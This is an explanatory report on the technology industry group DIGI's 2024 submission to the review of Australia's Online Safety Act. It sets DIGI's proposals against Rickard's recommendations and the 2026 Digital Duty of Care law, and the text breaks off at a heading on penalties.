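# DIGI's submission to the 2024 review of Australia's Online Safety Act

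## What was the 2024 review, and who is DIGI?

The Online Safety Act 2021 ("the Act") is Australia's main law on harmful material and conduct online. It took effect in January 2022. A regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, administers it, and "eSafety" is the usual name for both the Commissioner and her office. During 2024 Delia Rickard, a former consumer regulator, reviewed the Act for the federal government. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI) was among those that made submissions to her review. DIGI is a non-profit association whose members then included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

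DIGI (2024) asked Rickard for a narrower law, with obligations that rose with the risk a service posed, one common set of enforceable standards, no special rules for particular technologies such as AI, and more checks on eSafety's discretion. It preferred those standards to a broad duty of care. But Rickard (2024) recommended a duty of care in *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, and on 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a law creating one, which requires online services to take steps against foreseeable harm to their users. Some of DIGI's other requests were more successful.

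### How the Act worked in 2024

In 2015, as Rickard recounts, Parliament created a Children's eSafety Commissioner who could have serious cyberbullying of children taken down. It extended the office's remit to all Australians in 2017 and, after a further review, passed the Online Safety Act in 2021.

Removing material in response to complaints was still central to the Act in 2024. Four schemes dealt with cyberbullying of children, serious abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal or restricted material (the Online Content Scheme). Under the two bullying and abuse schemes, a victim complained to the service first, and eSafety could issue a removal notice if the material was not taken down within 48 hours. In practice eSafety often just asked the platform to remove the material, which Rickard thought was the quickest way to get it taken down. The highest penalty under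 the Act was A$782,500. In 2023–24 eSafety received more than 13,000 complaints under the three schemes that protect individuals and more than 13,000 under the Online Content Scheme.

The Online Content Scheme sorts material into two classes taken from the National Classification Scheme, which rates films, publications and computer games. Class 1 is material that the Classification Board, which assigns those ratings, would refuse to classify, such as child sexual abuse material. Class 2 is broadly material unsuitable for people under 18, including pornography. The Board has never seen most of what people post online, so eSafety has to estimate what the Board would decide, and can ask it for advice. eSafety can order the removal of Class 1 material hosted anywhere in the world, but can order the removal of Class 2 material only if the service operates from Australia.

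The industry codes are also limited to those two classes. The Commissioner asks bodies that represent a section of the online industry to draft a code for it. If the draft meets her requirements, she registers it and can then enforce it. If the industry produces no adequate code, she writes an equally binding standard herself. Drafting ran in two phases, first for Class 1 material and then for Class 2. By July 2024, six Class 1 codes were in force. The Commissioner had declined to register the drafts for two other sections of the industry and was finishing standards for them. Consultation on the Class 2 codes had begun.

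The communications minister also sets the Basic Online Safety Expectations ("the Expectations"), which sit alongside the codes. They include taking reasonable steps to minimise Class 1 material and having measures in place to keep children away from Class 2 material. A service that falls short faces no penalty, but the Commissioner can send it a reporting notice, a formal demand for an account of how it is meeting the Expectations, with at least 28 days to reply. She can also publish her findings. The Expectations therefore covered some of the same ground as the binding codes, and DIGI commented at length on this overlap.

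Which code or standard applied to a service depended on which of eight sections of the industry it belonged to.

| Section in the Act | In plain words | Class 1 rules in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media services | Services mainly for social interaction online | Code |
| Relevant electronic services | Services for sending messages to other people | Standard in preparation |
| Designated internet services | Most other websites, apps and online services | Standard in preparation |
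| Internet search engine services | Search engines | Code |
| App distribution services | App stores | Code |
| Hosting services | Services that store online material for others | Code |
| Internet carriage services | Internet service providers | Code |
| Equipment providers | Those who make, supply, maintain or install devices for getting online | Code |

A "relevant electronic service" is, roughly, anything people use to write or talk to one another, such as email, SMS, chat apps, dating services and games in which players can communicate. A "designated internet service" is one that the other sections don't cover, and this category includes most of the web. DIGI's examples of services in this single legal category were an app that tells the time of day, cloud storage, operating systems, the websites of cafes and plumbers, and pornography sites.

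The boundaries between sections were also unclear. The Act counted a service as social media only if social interaction was its "sole or primary purpose", yet many social media services carry private messaging, and some messaging services now host large communities. A search engine that generates its own answers starts to resemble a designated internet service. Rickard repeatedly heard that the eight sections were too complex and did not suit their purpose, so DIGI's complaint was common.

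### The Rickard review

The Act required an independent review within three years of coming into force. Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, brought the review forward by a year and appointed Rickard to lead it. Rickard had been deputy chair of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission for more than a decade.

Her terms of reference were broad, covering the existing complaint schemes, harms that the Act did not explicitly address, the adequacy of penalties and of eSafety's powers, and ways to ensure that industry acts in the best interests of the child. They also included the question of whether the Act should include a duty of care, months before DIGI argued against one. The Australian Government's consultation page, *Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, also lists generative AI, deepfakes and algorithms as subjects.

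The review received more than 2,200 responses, but only 169 were substantive submissions. More than 1,600 came from a single online campaign by the Free Speech Union of Australia, and over 500 were short comments. Rickard also held 30 meetings with community and civil society organisations, 22 with government and law enforcement agencies, 18 with the technology industry, and two with officials from the United Kingdom and the European Union. Seven of these 72 meetings were roundtables.

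DIGI was one of many contributors to the review, and it sometimes agreed with unexpected ones. Industry and eSafety, for instance, both thought the National Classification Scheme no longer suited eSafety's work. When a view appears in both DIGI's submission and Rickard's report, she may well have heard it from several people.

### DIGI's two roles

DIGI advocates for the digital industry in Australia. In its submission, DIGI listed thirteen companies as founding members: Apple, Discord, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, Twitch, X and Yahoo.

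DIGI's members are mostly very large platforms. Its examples of the Act's overreach, the cafe website and the bus timetable app, belong to businesses outside its membership. The argument about them may still be sound. But DIGI also suggested that Rickard reconsider whether the Act should cover email, as a low-risk service, and several of its members run some of the world's largest email services.

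In its second role, DIGI led the drafting of the Act's Class 1 industry codes with Communications Alliance, a telecommunications industry association. More than 285 industry participants took part in the work, which lasted 21 months according to DIGI's covering letter, or 20 according to a later page of the same document. DIGI later asked Rickard to do away with the codes it had helped write.

This gave DIGI practical knowledge of the system that few others had, but also a stake in the explanation of what went wrong. DIGI blamed the Commissioner's refusal of two draft codes on flaws in the design of the Act, saying that the two relevant sections grouped together services with very different functions and risks. Rickard's own criticism of the sections lends this explanation some support, but it is probably incomplete. Elsewhere in the submission, DIGI acknowledged that industry and the Commissioner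 had been far apart on what services should do to detect Class 1 material proactively. Better categories would not have settled that disagreement, because it was about how much to require.

### The submission

DIGI's submission, number 144 to the review, is 34 pages long and dated 1 July 2024, ten days after public consultation closed. Jennifer Duxbury, DIGI's director of policy, regulatory affairs and research, signed it. The submission responds to questions from Rickard's issues paper and makes fifteen recommendations, lettered A to O.

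DIGI's main request, in A and B, is for a common set of mandatory requirements to replace the Expectations, codes and standards, with a scope that leaves out services with low risk or limited functions. C would require the Commissioner to consider proportionality, technical capability and human rights, among other things. D would keep the Act's stated objects, and E would make the rules technology-neutral, so that they address a harm whatever technology produces it. F and G return to scope and to the eight sections. H would separate the job of the codes from that of the Expectations, I to L concern the classification of content, and M concerns the way eSafety administers the Expectations. N would delay the Class 2 codes, or at least allow twelve months to write them. O would base any new powers for the Commissioner on a thorough evaluation of the existing ones.

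Some of these proposals are fallbacks. H applies only if Parliament keeps the instruments that A would replace, and L applies only if it keeps the link to the National Classification Scheme that DIGI wanted to cut. This is why the fifteen include both abolishing the Expectations and giving them an advisory board.

DIGI lists its recommendations in a summary at the front and again at the end of each section, but the two sets differ. Recommendations A, B, C and D in the summary become B, C, D and E in the body, and the letters match from F onward. Technology neutrality, which is E in the summary, has no letter in the body, although DIGI argues for it there at length. The body also adds the best interests of the child to the matters the Commissioner should consider. From here on, this report uses the summary's letters, A to O.

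An appendix lists fifteen other government processes that touched on the same subjects. They included the recent amendment of the Expectations, the two unfinished standards, a pilot of age-assurance technology, reform of the classification scheme, the review of the Privacy Act, a bill on misinformation and a parliamentary inquiry into AI. DIGI said it was hard to give detailed feedback on the Act because so many of these were unfinished or only just complete. It wanted the communications department to explain how it would coordinate and sequence them.

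### From review to law

Rowland, the Minister for Communications, announced the review on 22 November 2023. Rickard published her issues paper on 29 April 2024 and delivered her report, with 67 recommendations, on 31 October. Rowland tabled the report in February 2025. By then the government had already committed to a duty of care.

The Australian Government published its formal response another fourteen months later, on 14 April 2026. It undertook to implement or further consider 64 of the 67 recommendations, which leaves unclear how many it had accepted outright. The government's issues paper *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) followed in May and set out the proposed framework for the duty.

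The Australian Government took comments on an exposure draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), from 8 to 22 September. The bill reached Parliament in October, on the 15th according to Faisal's *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (2026). The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee published its inquiry report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), on 20 November. Parliament passed the bill five days later, after the government made a deal with the Greens (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026). The opposition and the United States had warned of censorship (AsiaOne, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

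The law did not all take effect when it passed. In the September draft, the Australian Government proposed that Schedule 1, which covers removal notices and the disclosure of information, start the day after royal assent, and that Schedules 2 and 3 start twelve months after assent. The House of Representatives later amended the bill, so the final timetable may differ. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the government intends the duty to eventually replace the older codes and standards, after a transition period.

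## Why did DIGI prefer common standards to a duty of care?

By 2024, a large platform in Australia could have to follow three sets of rules on the same subject, and DIGI wanted a single set. The common standards in recommendation A would require each service to take steps to reduce online safety risks, in proportion to how risky the service was. DIGI thought this would save the government from constantly updating rules for narrow categories of service. It also thought this would bring Australia closer to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

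DIGI's complaint about overlap was fair. It counted seven subjects, including risk assessment, user complaints and the proactive detection of material, where the Expectations overlapped with the social media code or the two new standards. In its 2023 guidance, eSafety told companies that complying with a code was relevant to meeting the Expectations but would not by itself establish that they had met them. A company could therefore comply fully with a binding code and still fall short of an expectation that was meant to be flexible.

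DIGI's standards would be common only to services with similar functions. Recommendation G would replace the Act's eight sections with an approach that took account of each service's risks and what it could legally and technically do.

### What a service is able to do

DIGI gave great weight to what services are technically able to do. An app store's operator does not see everything people post inside the apps it distributes. A search engine that licenses another company's index does not control the results. Internet providers may not lawfully interrupt the texts and emails their customers send each other.

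The hardest case is end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. PhotoDNA, a tool that recognises known images of child sexual abuse, has to examine an image to match it. DIGI said that an encrypted service could not scan messages this way without compromising their security. It accepted that such services could find other ways to disrupt and deter people who share abuse images, and asked for the flexibility to choose them.

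Rickard also valued encryption as a defence against security breaches, but she listed it among the features that make a service riskier. She would want a new risk assessment if a company added it to direct messages. Her approach, unlike DIGI's, accounts for the fact that a company often chooses what it is able to see. A rule that requires less of services that cannot inspect messages gives companies a reason to stop inspecting them, unless it requires more of those services in some other way. DIGI's wording would allow such extra requirements but would not guarantee them.

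### The calculator app

Rickard's issues paper asked whether a service's obligations should depend on its risk or its reach, meaning how many people use it. DIGI replied that reach was relevant, especially for social media, but should not override other factors. It gave the example of a calculator app, which millions of people may have but cannot use to meet strangers or see other users' posts. If the chance of harm to each user is close to zero, the total harm stays close to zero however many users there are. By contrast, a forum where a few thousand people swap methods of self-harm is far more dangerous.

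The example is valid, and Rickard's scheme allows for it. She proposed that services used by more than 10 per cent of the population, or roughly 2.7 million people, should start in the top tier of obligations. But she exempted popular services from the full risk-assessment duties if their functions are so limited that they clearly pose no relevant risk. eSafety could also move a small but dangerous service into the top tier.

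However, DIGI's Recommendations B and F went further than lighter obligations and would take low-risk services out of the Act's scope altogether. This is a problem because somebody can post an intimate image on almost any site that accepts uploads, and Rickard wanted eSafety to be able to act wherever that happened. Tiers would spare small businesses the paperwork while keeping eSafety's removal power in place. DIGI objected that companies in scope had to rely on eSafety's discretion not to enforce rules against harmless services. That was a reasonable objection to the existing Act, but it is much weaker against a law that sets out the tiers and the criteria for them.

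The calculator also does little to support DIGI's suggestion about email. DIGI called the app safe because of its purpose and its lack of interactive features, but the purpose of email is to let people contact each other. The European and British laws leave email out, which is a better argument for DIGI's suggestion.

### Which harms should count?

DIGI complained that the Act required companies to address harm but did not define it. It wanted Parliament to set a list of harms that concentrated on physical and psychological harm to individual users. Other laws would deal with economic, reputational and societal harm. DIGI classed misinformation and hate speech against groups of people as societal harms, and argued that separate laws could better target the services involved and consider freedom of speech more carefully. The Act would still cover hate directed at a particular person.

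Rickard proposed five categories for special attention:

- harms to young people, including sexual exploitation and bullying;
- harms to mental and physical wellbeing, including attacks on people or groups because of characteristics such as race or religion;
- the promotion of harmful practices, such as self-harm and disordered eating;
- threats to national security and social cohesion, such as the promotion of terrorism;
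- other illegal content and conduct.

| Harm | DIGI's proposal | Rickard's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or psychological harm to a user | Covered | Covered |
| Hate speech against a group | Left to other laws | Covered |
| Misinformation | Left to other laws | Left to other laws for now |
| Scams and similar financial harm | Left to other laws | Left to other laws for now |
| Harm to people who do not use the service | Not mentioned | Covered |

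The last row matters because a service can be used to harm people who don't use it. A woman whose former partner posts her intimate images may have no account on the site, and a child whose abuse is livestreamed is unlikely to use the service that carries it.

Harms are also difficult to sort by type. In financial sextortion, a scammer tricks someone, often a teenage boy, into sending a sexual image and then threatens to show it to his family unless he pays. The harm is partly economic and partly reputational, but the worst of it is psychological, and some victims have killed themselves. Reports of sexual extortion to eSafety rose from 432 in 2018–19 to 6,187 in 2022–23, although greater awareness of its scheme may explain part of the increase. DIGI's definition would probably cover sextortion because of the psychological harm, but it is less clear whether a company would have to act before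 that harm appeared.

DIGI recommended its standards as "harms agnostic", able to cope with new problems without frequent changes to the law. But if Parliament has to define each harm before the standards apply to it, new harms will require new legislation. Parliament could avoid this by using broad categories, as Rickard did, but that would provide less of the certainty DIGI wanted.

### Harmful or offensive?

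The National Classification Scheme dates from 1995 and deals mainly with finished works before their commercial release. According to DIGI, its central test is how offensive the material is. DIGI thought this was the wrong test for a law about harm, and impractical for the enormous amount of material that people post online. It recommended judging lawful material by its harmfulness (Recommendation I) and setting clear criteria for material, such as pornography, that calls for age restrictions (Recommendation J). The scheme doesn't define pornography, so eSafety had to use its own definition when it studied children's exposure to it.

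DIGI gave the example of a bystander's footage of a terrorist attack. The footage is Class 1 if it advocates terrorism, but not if it is merely part of public discussion. DIGI said that eSafety had not explained how it would classify the footage if somebody shared it without comment.

Rickard agreed that the Act should stop relying on the classification scheme, although she thought DIGI's contrast between offence and harm, which eSafety had also drawn, was "overplayed to an extent". She proposed shorter lists of Class 1 and Class 2 material, tied where possible to the criminal law. Fetish material that involves consenting adults and no injury would move from Class 1 to Class 2, while depictions of choking during sex would be Class 1. Strong language, which can be enough by itself to give a film an adult rating, would no longer count.

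But much of the old scheme would remain. Rickard wanted the new definitions to follow that scheme's standards as far as possible, and her Class 2 list still includes violence that is "gratuitous or excessive". Someone at eSafety or a platform would have to decide what is excessive. DIGI's approach has the same difficulty, since people disagree about how much harm lawful material does and how much harm justifies restricting it. DIGI offered to help policymakers work out an alternative but didn't propose a threshold.

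Recommendation K would require companies to write and enforce terms of use that prohibit harmful content, taking their level of risk into account. A platform can use such terms to remove a foreign user's post without first settling which country's law applies. But elsewhere DIGI had criticised eSafety for expecting companies to ban all unlawful and harmful activity in their terms, because this left companies to decide contested questions that belonged to Parliament. Recommendation K would cause the same problem unless Parliament first supplied the definitions DIGI was asking for.

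### The argument against a duty of care

DIGI made its case against a duty of care in one paragraph (1.7.7). It argued that common standards would be easier to enforce, because enforcing a duty of care means showing that a lack of care has caused users "objectively ascertainable injury". It added that courts consider the proximity, or closeness, of the relationship between the two sides. It rejected the issues paper's comparison with work safety law, arguing that an employer's duty comes from a "fiduciary" relationship, one of special trust, which platforms do not have with their users. It also said that many online harms result from users' own choices and how they treat one another.

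The point about injury is correct for negligence, the branch of law in which people sue over carelessness. Digital Rights Watch, in *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), traced the modern duty to the 1932 case *Donoghue v Stevenson*. To win, a person must show that the defendant owed them a duty and that breaking it caused damage. But the issues paper had asked about "additional statutory duties". Parliament can write a duty that a company breaks by failing to take the required steps, and let a regulator enforce it before anyone gets hurt.

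Australia's work safety law already makes safety failures an offence without requiring proof of injury. Under section 33 of the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, a business commits an offence if it fails to comply with its safety duty. For the more serious offence in section 32, prosecutors must also prove that the failure exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury or illness, but not that anyone was hurt.

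A lack of proximity is also a poor objection to a statutory duty. Proximity bears on whether a duty exists, and Parliament settles that by passing the law. Even in negligence, the parties need not have a close relationship, as the manufacturer in *Donoghue* had never dealt with the woman who drank the ginger beer. In *Sullivan v Moody* (2001), Australia's High Court declined to treat proximity as the general test for a duty of care.

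DIGI was mistaken about employment. An employer's duty to keep staff safe comes from negligence, the employment contract and statute. Fiduciary duties are duties of loyalty, and in employment it is usually the employee who owes them. The work safety Act also protects people who are not employees. Section 19 covers contractors and volunteers, and requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put other people at risk. That last requirement covers a shop's customers, who are a closer match for a platform's users than employees are.

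DIGI had a stronger point when it said that users harm each other. A platform does not write the bully's messages, and it has less control over its users than an employer has over its staff. That should affect how much the law can reasonably demand, but a platform can still have influence. Rickard quoted the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia, which argued that platforms are not neutral carriers because their recommendation and moderation systems affect what people see. She also reproduced a newspaper account of a father whose daughter died in 2023 after suffering from anorexia. He said that she had searched for dieting content on Instagram and that the service then presented her with "more and more of it". His account cannot establish what caused her illness, but it shows how a user's choice and a company's design can both contribute.

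DIGI's enforcement argument is partly right. Specific rules have an advantage because it is easier to prove that a company has no button for reporting abuse than to prove that it failed to take reasonable care. But DIGI's main standard, that services take proportionate steps to minimise risk, is not specific either. A regulator would have to argue about what was proportionate in much the same way as it would argue about what was reasonable.

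### Rickard's alternative

Rickard's duty would require services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. At least once a year, the riskiest and most popular services would have to identify risks, act to reduce them, measure the results and report to eSafety. They would also have to reassess the risks before making significant changes. Four categories would replace the Act's eight industry sections: online platforms; search engines and app stores; infrastructure such as web hosting; and equipment and operating systems.

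The reviewer considered making the Expectations enforceable, which would have been closer to what DIGI wanted. She decided against it because the minister would have to keep adding to them as new harms appeared, although the companies would usually see those harms first. This is a strong objection to a fixed list of standards. It is weaker against DIGI's general standard of proportionate steps, but that standard is already close to a duty of care.

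For similar reasons, Rickard preferred one duty to the several duties in Britain's Online Safety Act, many of which concern particular kinds of content. Reset.Tech had told her it was unclear how the British law would deal with designs that deceive users or keep children online longer. DIGI's recommendations I to K are mostly about content, so they would leave a similar gap unless the general standard filled it.

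DIGI and Rickard differed mainly over how a company could know it had done enough. Rickard would let eSafety write binding codes to fill out parts of the duty, but a company that followed a code could still breach the duty. She wanted companies to keep improving after they had met the minimum. DIGI's members would therefore still face some of the uncertainty they disliked in the Expectations, and the duty, unlike the Expectations, would be enforceable.

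### The 2026 duty and private lawsuits

The 2026 law requires services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment" (Information Age, *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (The Point, 2026) describes this as an environment in which people are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct". The law applies to social media, games, apps, AI chatbots and other services (Telecompaper, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*). It covers design as well as content. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year and flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

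DIGI lost the argument over a duty of care, but it may get the simpler structure it wanted once the duty replaces the codes and standards. The law firm Mallesons, in *Digital duty of care* (2026), expected the regime in the September draft to replace the Expectations as well. The draft also covered a fairly narrow range of harms. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought it was unlikely to cover risks to elections or democracy, which the European law does cover. DIGI had wanted to leave such societal harms to other legislation.

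DIGI's complaint about vagueness persisted. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, said that the bill relied on "undefined concepts of harm". The bill did distinguish seriously harmful material from material harmful to children, but the Senate committee still had to consider whether those definitions, and the standard in section 26, which contains the duty, were clear enough.

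The Senate also added a private right to sue, as part of the government's deal with the Greens. This goes further than the work safety Act, which gives injured people no right to sue over a breach. Taylor (2026) wrote in *Digital duty of care laws* that users could seek damages for "recognised psychological harm" linked to addictive features or harmful content.

DIGI's point about injury matters again here because, although eSafety can act on a company's failure to take appropriate action, a person who wants compensation will ordinarily have to show that the failure harmed them. That will often be difficult. Someone with depression or an eating disorder may have used several platforms and had troubles offline as well, and the company's lawyers will point to these other possible causes. The statute at least establishes that the company owed a duty, and the company's written risk assessments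 could help show that it foresaw the danger.

Two American cases suggest that the difficulty is not always decisive. Information Age reported that in March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube over platform designs that were dangerous for young people, and that Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states. Those cases arose under American law, so they are only a rough guide to what Australian courts will do.

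Some critics worried, conversely, that suing would be too easy. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) warned of frivolous lawsuits. Having to prove recognised harm should stop many weak claims from succeeding, but companies would still have to pay to defend against them.

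Searches found no DIGI statement on the duty from 2025 or 2026, so its view by then is unknown. The Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care summary of consultation outcomes* (2026) reports broad support for a duty and a belief within industry that it could make regulation less complex. Complexity had been one of DIGI's main complaints in 2024, but the summary describes industry in general, and DIGI may not have shared that belief.

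## What did DIGI want changed in the Basic Online Safety Expectations and eSafety's powers?

DIGI wanted its common standards to replace the Expectations, but it also made proposals in case Parliament kept them. It complained that eSafety had turned flexible principles into "quasi-mandatory" rules, and that a company publicly accused of falling short had no effective way to clear its name. It had similar complaints about how the Commissioner classified content and oversaw the codes, and it opposed giving her more powers until her existing ones had been evaluated.

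### How the Expectations hardened

In 2021 the communications department presented the Expectations as a flexible alternative to traditional regulation. Companies would decide how to meet them and report on what they had done. Codes and standards would set specific minimum requirements for Class 1 and Class 2 material. DIGI thought eSafety had since blurred the distinction between the Expectations and the codes and standards.

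According to DIGI, many of the Expectations call only for reasonable steps. In September 2023 eSafety published guidance listing things that companies "should" or "should not" do, and section 7(2) of the Expectations obliges companies to have regard to such guidance. eSafety then used reporting notices to ask companies whether they took particular steps, many of which are not in the Expectations, and it could publish its view of the answers. DIGI argued that this could make a company look negligent for choosing a different, perhaps equally good, method.

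Complying with a code was no defence, because eSafety treated the codes as a minimum. eSafety had also issued the guidance without consulting industry, although the department had told companies in 2021 that it would consult them. DIGI argued that the harm a bad finding did to a company's reputation was itself a penalty, and largely irreversible, even though no fine followed.

Rickard called the Expectations "unenforceable" and wanted binding obligations instead. Her description is accurate, since eSafety could not fine a company for failing to meet an expectation, though it could embarrass the company. Embarrassment is much of the point of public reporting, and DIGI agreed that transparency was a core aim of the system. DIGI's better complaint was that a company had no right to see a finding before the public did.

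In Recommendation H, DIGI proposed writing the 2021 distinction into the Act. Codes and standards would set the mandatory minimums for "high-impact content", and the Expectations would be flexible principles for companies to report against. This would make it clearer which rules could lead to a fine, but eSafety could still publish critical findings. It would also leave contradictions within individual instruments, such as one DIGI identified in the new standards. These split Class 1 into Class 1A, which covers child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, and Class 1B. Some provisions required a service to ban both, while others let the same service only restrict Class 1B.

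### Reporting notices

DIGI said the 28-day minimum for answering a reporting notice was too short to find the right data, especially when one notice covered several products. But it didn't propose a longer period or mention the deadline in any of its fifteen recommendations. DIGI also said there was no limit on how many periodic notices a company might have to answer in a year.

In Recommendation M, DIGI instead asked for five changes to the process. One was an annual plan in which eSafety would announce which companies it would question, why it had chosen them, when the notices would arrive, what questions they would contain and how it would judge the answers. Urgent notices would be exempt. Companies could start collecting data early, and the public would learn how eSafety chose its targets. DIGI said the selection process was unclear, since adult websites, dating sites and chat apps popular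 in culturally and linguistically diverse communities had not received any notices. The drawback is that if a new harm appeared mid-year, eSafety would have to wait for the next plan or argue that the matter was urgent.

DIGI also wanted an advisory board of industry, civil society and experts, which eSafety would consult about the plan. Although the board could only advise, it would need firm rules on conflicts of interest, because companies that expected to receive notices would be advising on who should receive them.

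Third, DIGI wanted notices to ask companies to explain what they were doing to meet an expectation, without making them confirm or deny that they took a specific step. An open question like this lets a company describe its best work and leave out the rest. Closed questions, such as whether a service scans uploads for known abuse images, produce answers that the public can compare. It is reasonable for companies to want room to explain, and eSafety could give them that room while still asking closed questions, but DIGI's wording would limit notices to the explanation.

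DIGI gave an example of why context matters. If a platform makes its reporting button easier to find, more users will report abuse, and eSafety may conclude that abuse is increasing.

A company would also receive eSafety's draft report and be able to challenge the findings before publication. This is the most persuasive item in Recommendation M. Australia's Auditor-General already has to show government agencies a proposed audit report, consider any comments received within 28 days and include them in the final version. A similar rule would let companies correct mistakes without giving them a veto. DIGI did not explain who would hear a challenge or how long it could last, and an open-ended right to contest findings could delay publication for months.

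Lastly, DIGI wanted a way for companies to protect confidential information. It warned that publishing details of safety systems could help people evade them, which is plausible for a platform's methods for detecting abuse images. But "commercial in confidence" covers much more. A company might use it to withhold the number of its moderators, which would be embarrassing to reveal but of little use to an offender.

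Rickard proposed adding an annual transparency report, which the riskiest and most popular services would write for eSafety and summarise on their own websites. Companies could presumably leave sensitive details out of the summary, but they could leave out unflattering ones too. eSafety would keep its power to demand reports from any service. The Australian Government supported this in principle in its *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2026) and undertook to retain the reporting powers.

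The Expectations will probably be abolished. The Australian Government's September draft deleted their definition from the Act and provided for "transparency reports" in a new section 192C. Information Age reported that the law as passed also supersedes the industry codes. This should remove most of the overlap that DIGI complained about, but a company that eSafety considers inadequate may now face a fine as well as bad publicity.

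### Checks on the Commissioner's decisions

DIGI said the Act did too little to make the Commissioner explain herself. Section 183 required eSafety to report how often it used its powers, but companies could not tell how it judged their compliance. DIGI also considered eSafety's consultation uneven. It praised how eSafety had developed its safety-by-design principles and revised the draft standards, and contrasted this with the guidance on the Expectations.

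Recommendation C would therefore list matters that the Commissioner had to consider when regulating. Her actions should be proportionate to the risk, take account of what a company could technically do, and be transparent, targeted and consistent. She would also have to consider human rights, which DIGI said included protection from exploitation and abuse as well as privacy and free expression. A duty to consider these matters would not dictate her decisions, but a court can set aside a decision if the official ignored something the law required her to consider.

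The September draft contained some of this in another form. Companies had to ensure a safe online environment only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Australian Government defined this in terms of the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, the methods available to reduce it, their cost and their effect on privacy. These factors limit what companies must do, while DIGI wanted to limit how the Commissioner behaves. In a dispute over the duty, both limits would often have a similar effect, because eSafety could not win by demanding something impracticable. But the factors in the draft would not help a company that objected to a burdensome reporting notice.

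Recommendation L, one of DIGI's fallback recommendations, dealt with eSafety's classification of content. DIGI compared eSafety's process with film classification, where the members of the Classification Board come from the wider community, a separate board reviews their decisions, and anyone can look the decisions up in a database. The eSafety Commissioner, by contrast, could decide alone how to classify online content. DIGI wanted published guidelines, a register of her decisions, and an independent board that could review them.

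With a register, eSafety could publish a decision, with reasons, on a bystander's footage of a terrorist attack that somebody had shared without comment, and every platform would have a precedent. Without one, each company has to guess, and DIGI thought that some would err on the side of removing too much. eSafety could publish only the unusual decisions, since publishing all of them would be a huge task given the thousands of complaints it receives. It could also describe the material without linking to it.

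DIGI overstated its case when it said there was no oversight of these decisions. Section 220 of the Act already let companies ask a tribunal to review many of eSafety's notices, and the Australian Government extended that right to several new kinds of notice in its September draft. DIGI had a stronger case when it said that companies had reasons not to use this right. It cited section 156, under which the Federal Court could order a social media service to stop operating if it broke certain rules twice in twelve months. A company that left material up while it challenged a notice would face a real risk if it lost. It could avoid that risk by removing the material before seeking review, but it would then have little reason to spend money defending someone else's post.

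Review also does little when eSafety makes an informal request, because there is no formal notice to challenge. Rickard wanted the Act to confirm that such requests were legitimate, as long as eSafety kept statistics on them. DIGI also praised eSafety's cooperative arrangements for quick removal. The public would learn little about material removed informally from a register of formal decisions or an appeals board.

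Rickard's proposal to cut the link with the classification scheme would have made most of Recommendation L unnecessary. The Australian Government only noted the proposal and put off a decision until it finishes reforming both the Act and the scheme. The September draft still used the term "Class 1" for notices that require search engines to delete links, so DIGI's fallback request may remain relevant for years.

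Rickard also proposed replacing the single Commissioner with a commission that would make decisions collectively. It would start with three members (a chair, a deputy chair and a commissioner) and could grow to nine. Its members would need a suitable mix of skills, and it would have to be open about how it worked. DIGI had not asked for this, but the change partly addresses the complaint that one person decided everything. Colleagues can catch a mistake or resist a bad idea, but they still work for the regulator, so a commission does not replace outside review. The Australian Government supported the commission in principle in April 2026, but its September draft still gave the powers to an eSafety Commissioner.

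### How long should codes take?

The Act let eSafety give industry as little as 120 days to draft a code. eSafety allowed six months for the Class 1 codes, but the work took about twenty months. DIGI said it took this long because industry had to write eight codes at once to a common set of requirements, and because it was hard to find anyone who could represent the catch-all section that covers most websites. It also said that the drafters relied on an eSafety position paper, and that the disagreement over proactive detection emerged only during drafting. DIGI thought earlier consultation on what was non-negotiable would have saved time.

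In Recommendation N, DIGI asked to delay the Class 2 codes until the government had considered the results of Rickard's review. Otherwise it wanted at least twelve months to write them, and elsewhere suggested twelve to eighteen. The request for more time was fair. The second round should have gone faster because both sides had learned from the first, but six months would still have been less than a third of the time the first round took.

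Deferring the Class 2 codes was a worse idea. They were intended largely to keep children away from pornography, which DIGI said it "wholeheartedly" supported. The government formally responded to the Rickard review 21 months after DIGI's submission, and under the timetable in the September draft, the duty of care would start no earlier than late November 2027. DIGI could not have known these dates, but an open-ended pause during a review always risks a long delay.

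The codes went ahead. *Digital Duty of Care* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) describes one that requires gaming services to check users' ages and keep under-18s out of games rated 18+. But DIGI had some reason to worry about wasted effort, because Schedule 3 of the September draft would repeal the industry codes and standards. Companies may have built systems to satisfy codes that last only a couple of years. Much of that work should still be useful, since the new duty also requires them to protect children from pornography.

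Industry may have less control over drafting the codes in future. Rickard wanted eSafety to write them itself, in close consultation with industry, academics and civil society, and to be able to enforce the duty before any code was ready. This would end arguments about whether companies had enough time to draft codes, but DIGI's members would lose the chance to write the first version. The Australian Government preferred rules made by government and open to scrutiny in Parliament, which is closer to DIGI's view that elected politicians should settle the contested questions.

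### Penalties

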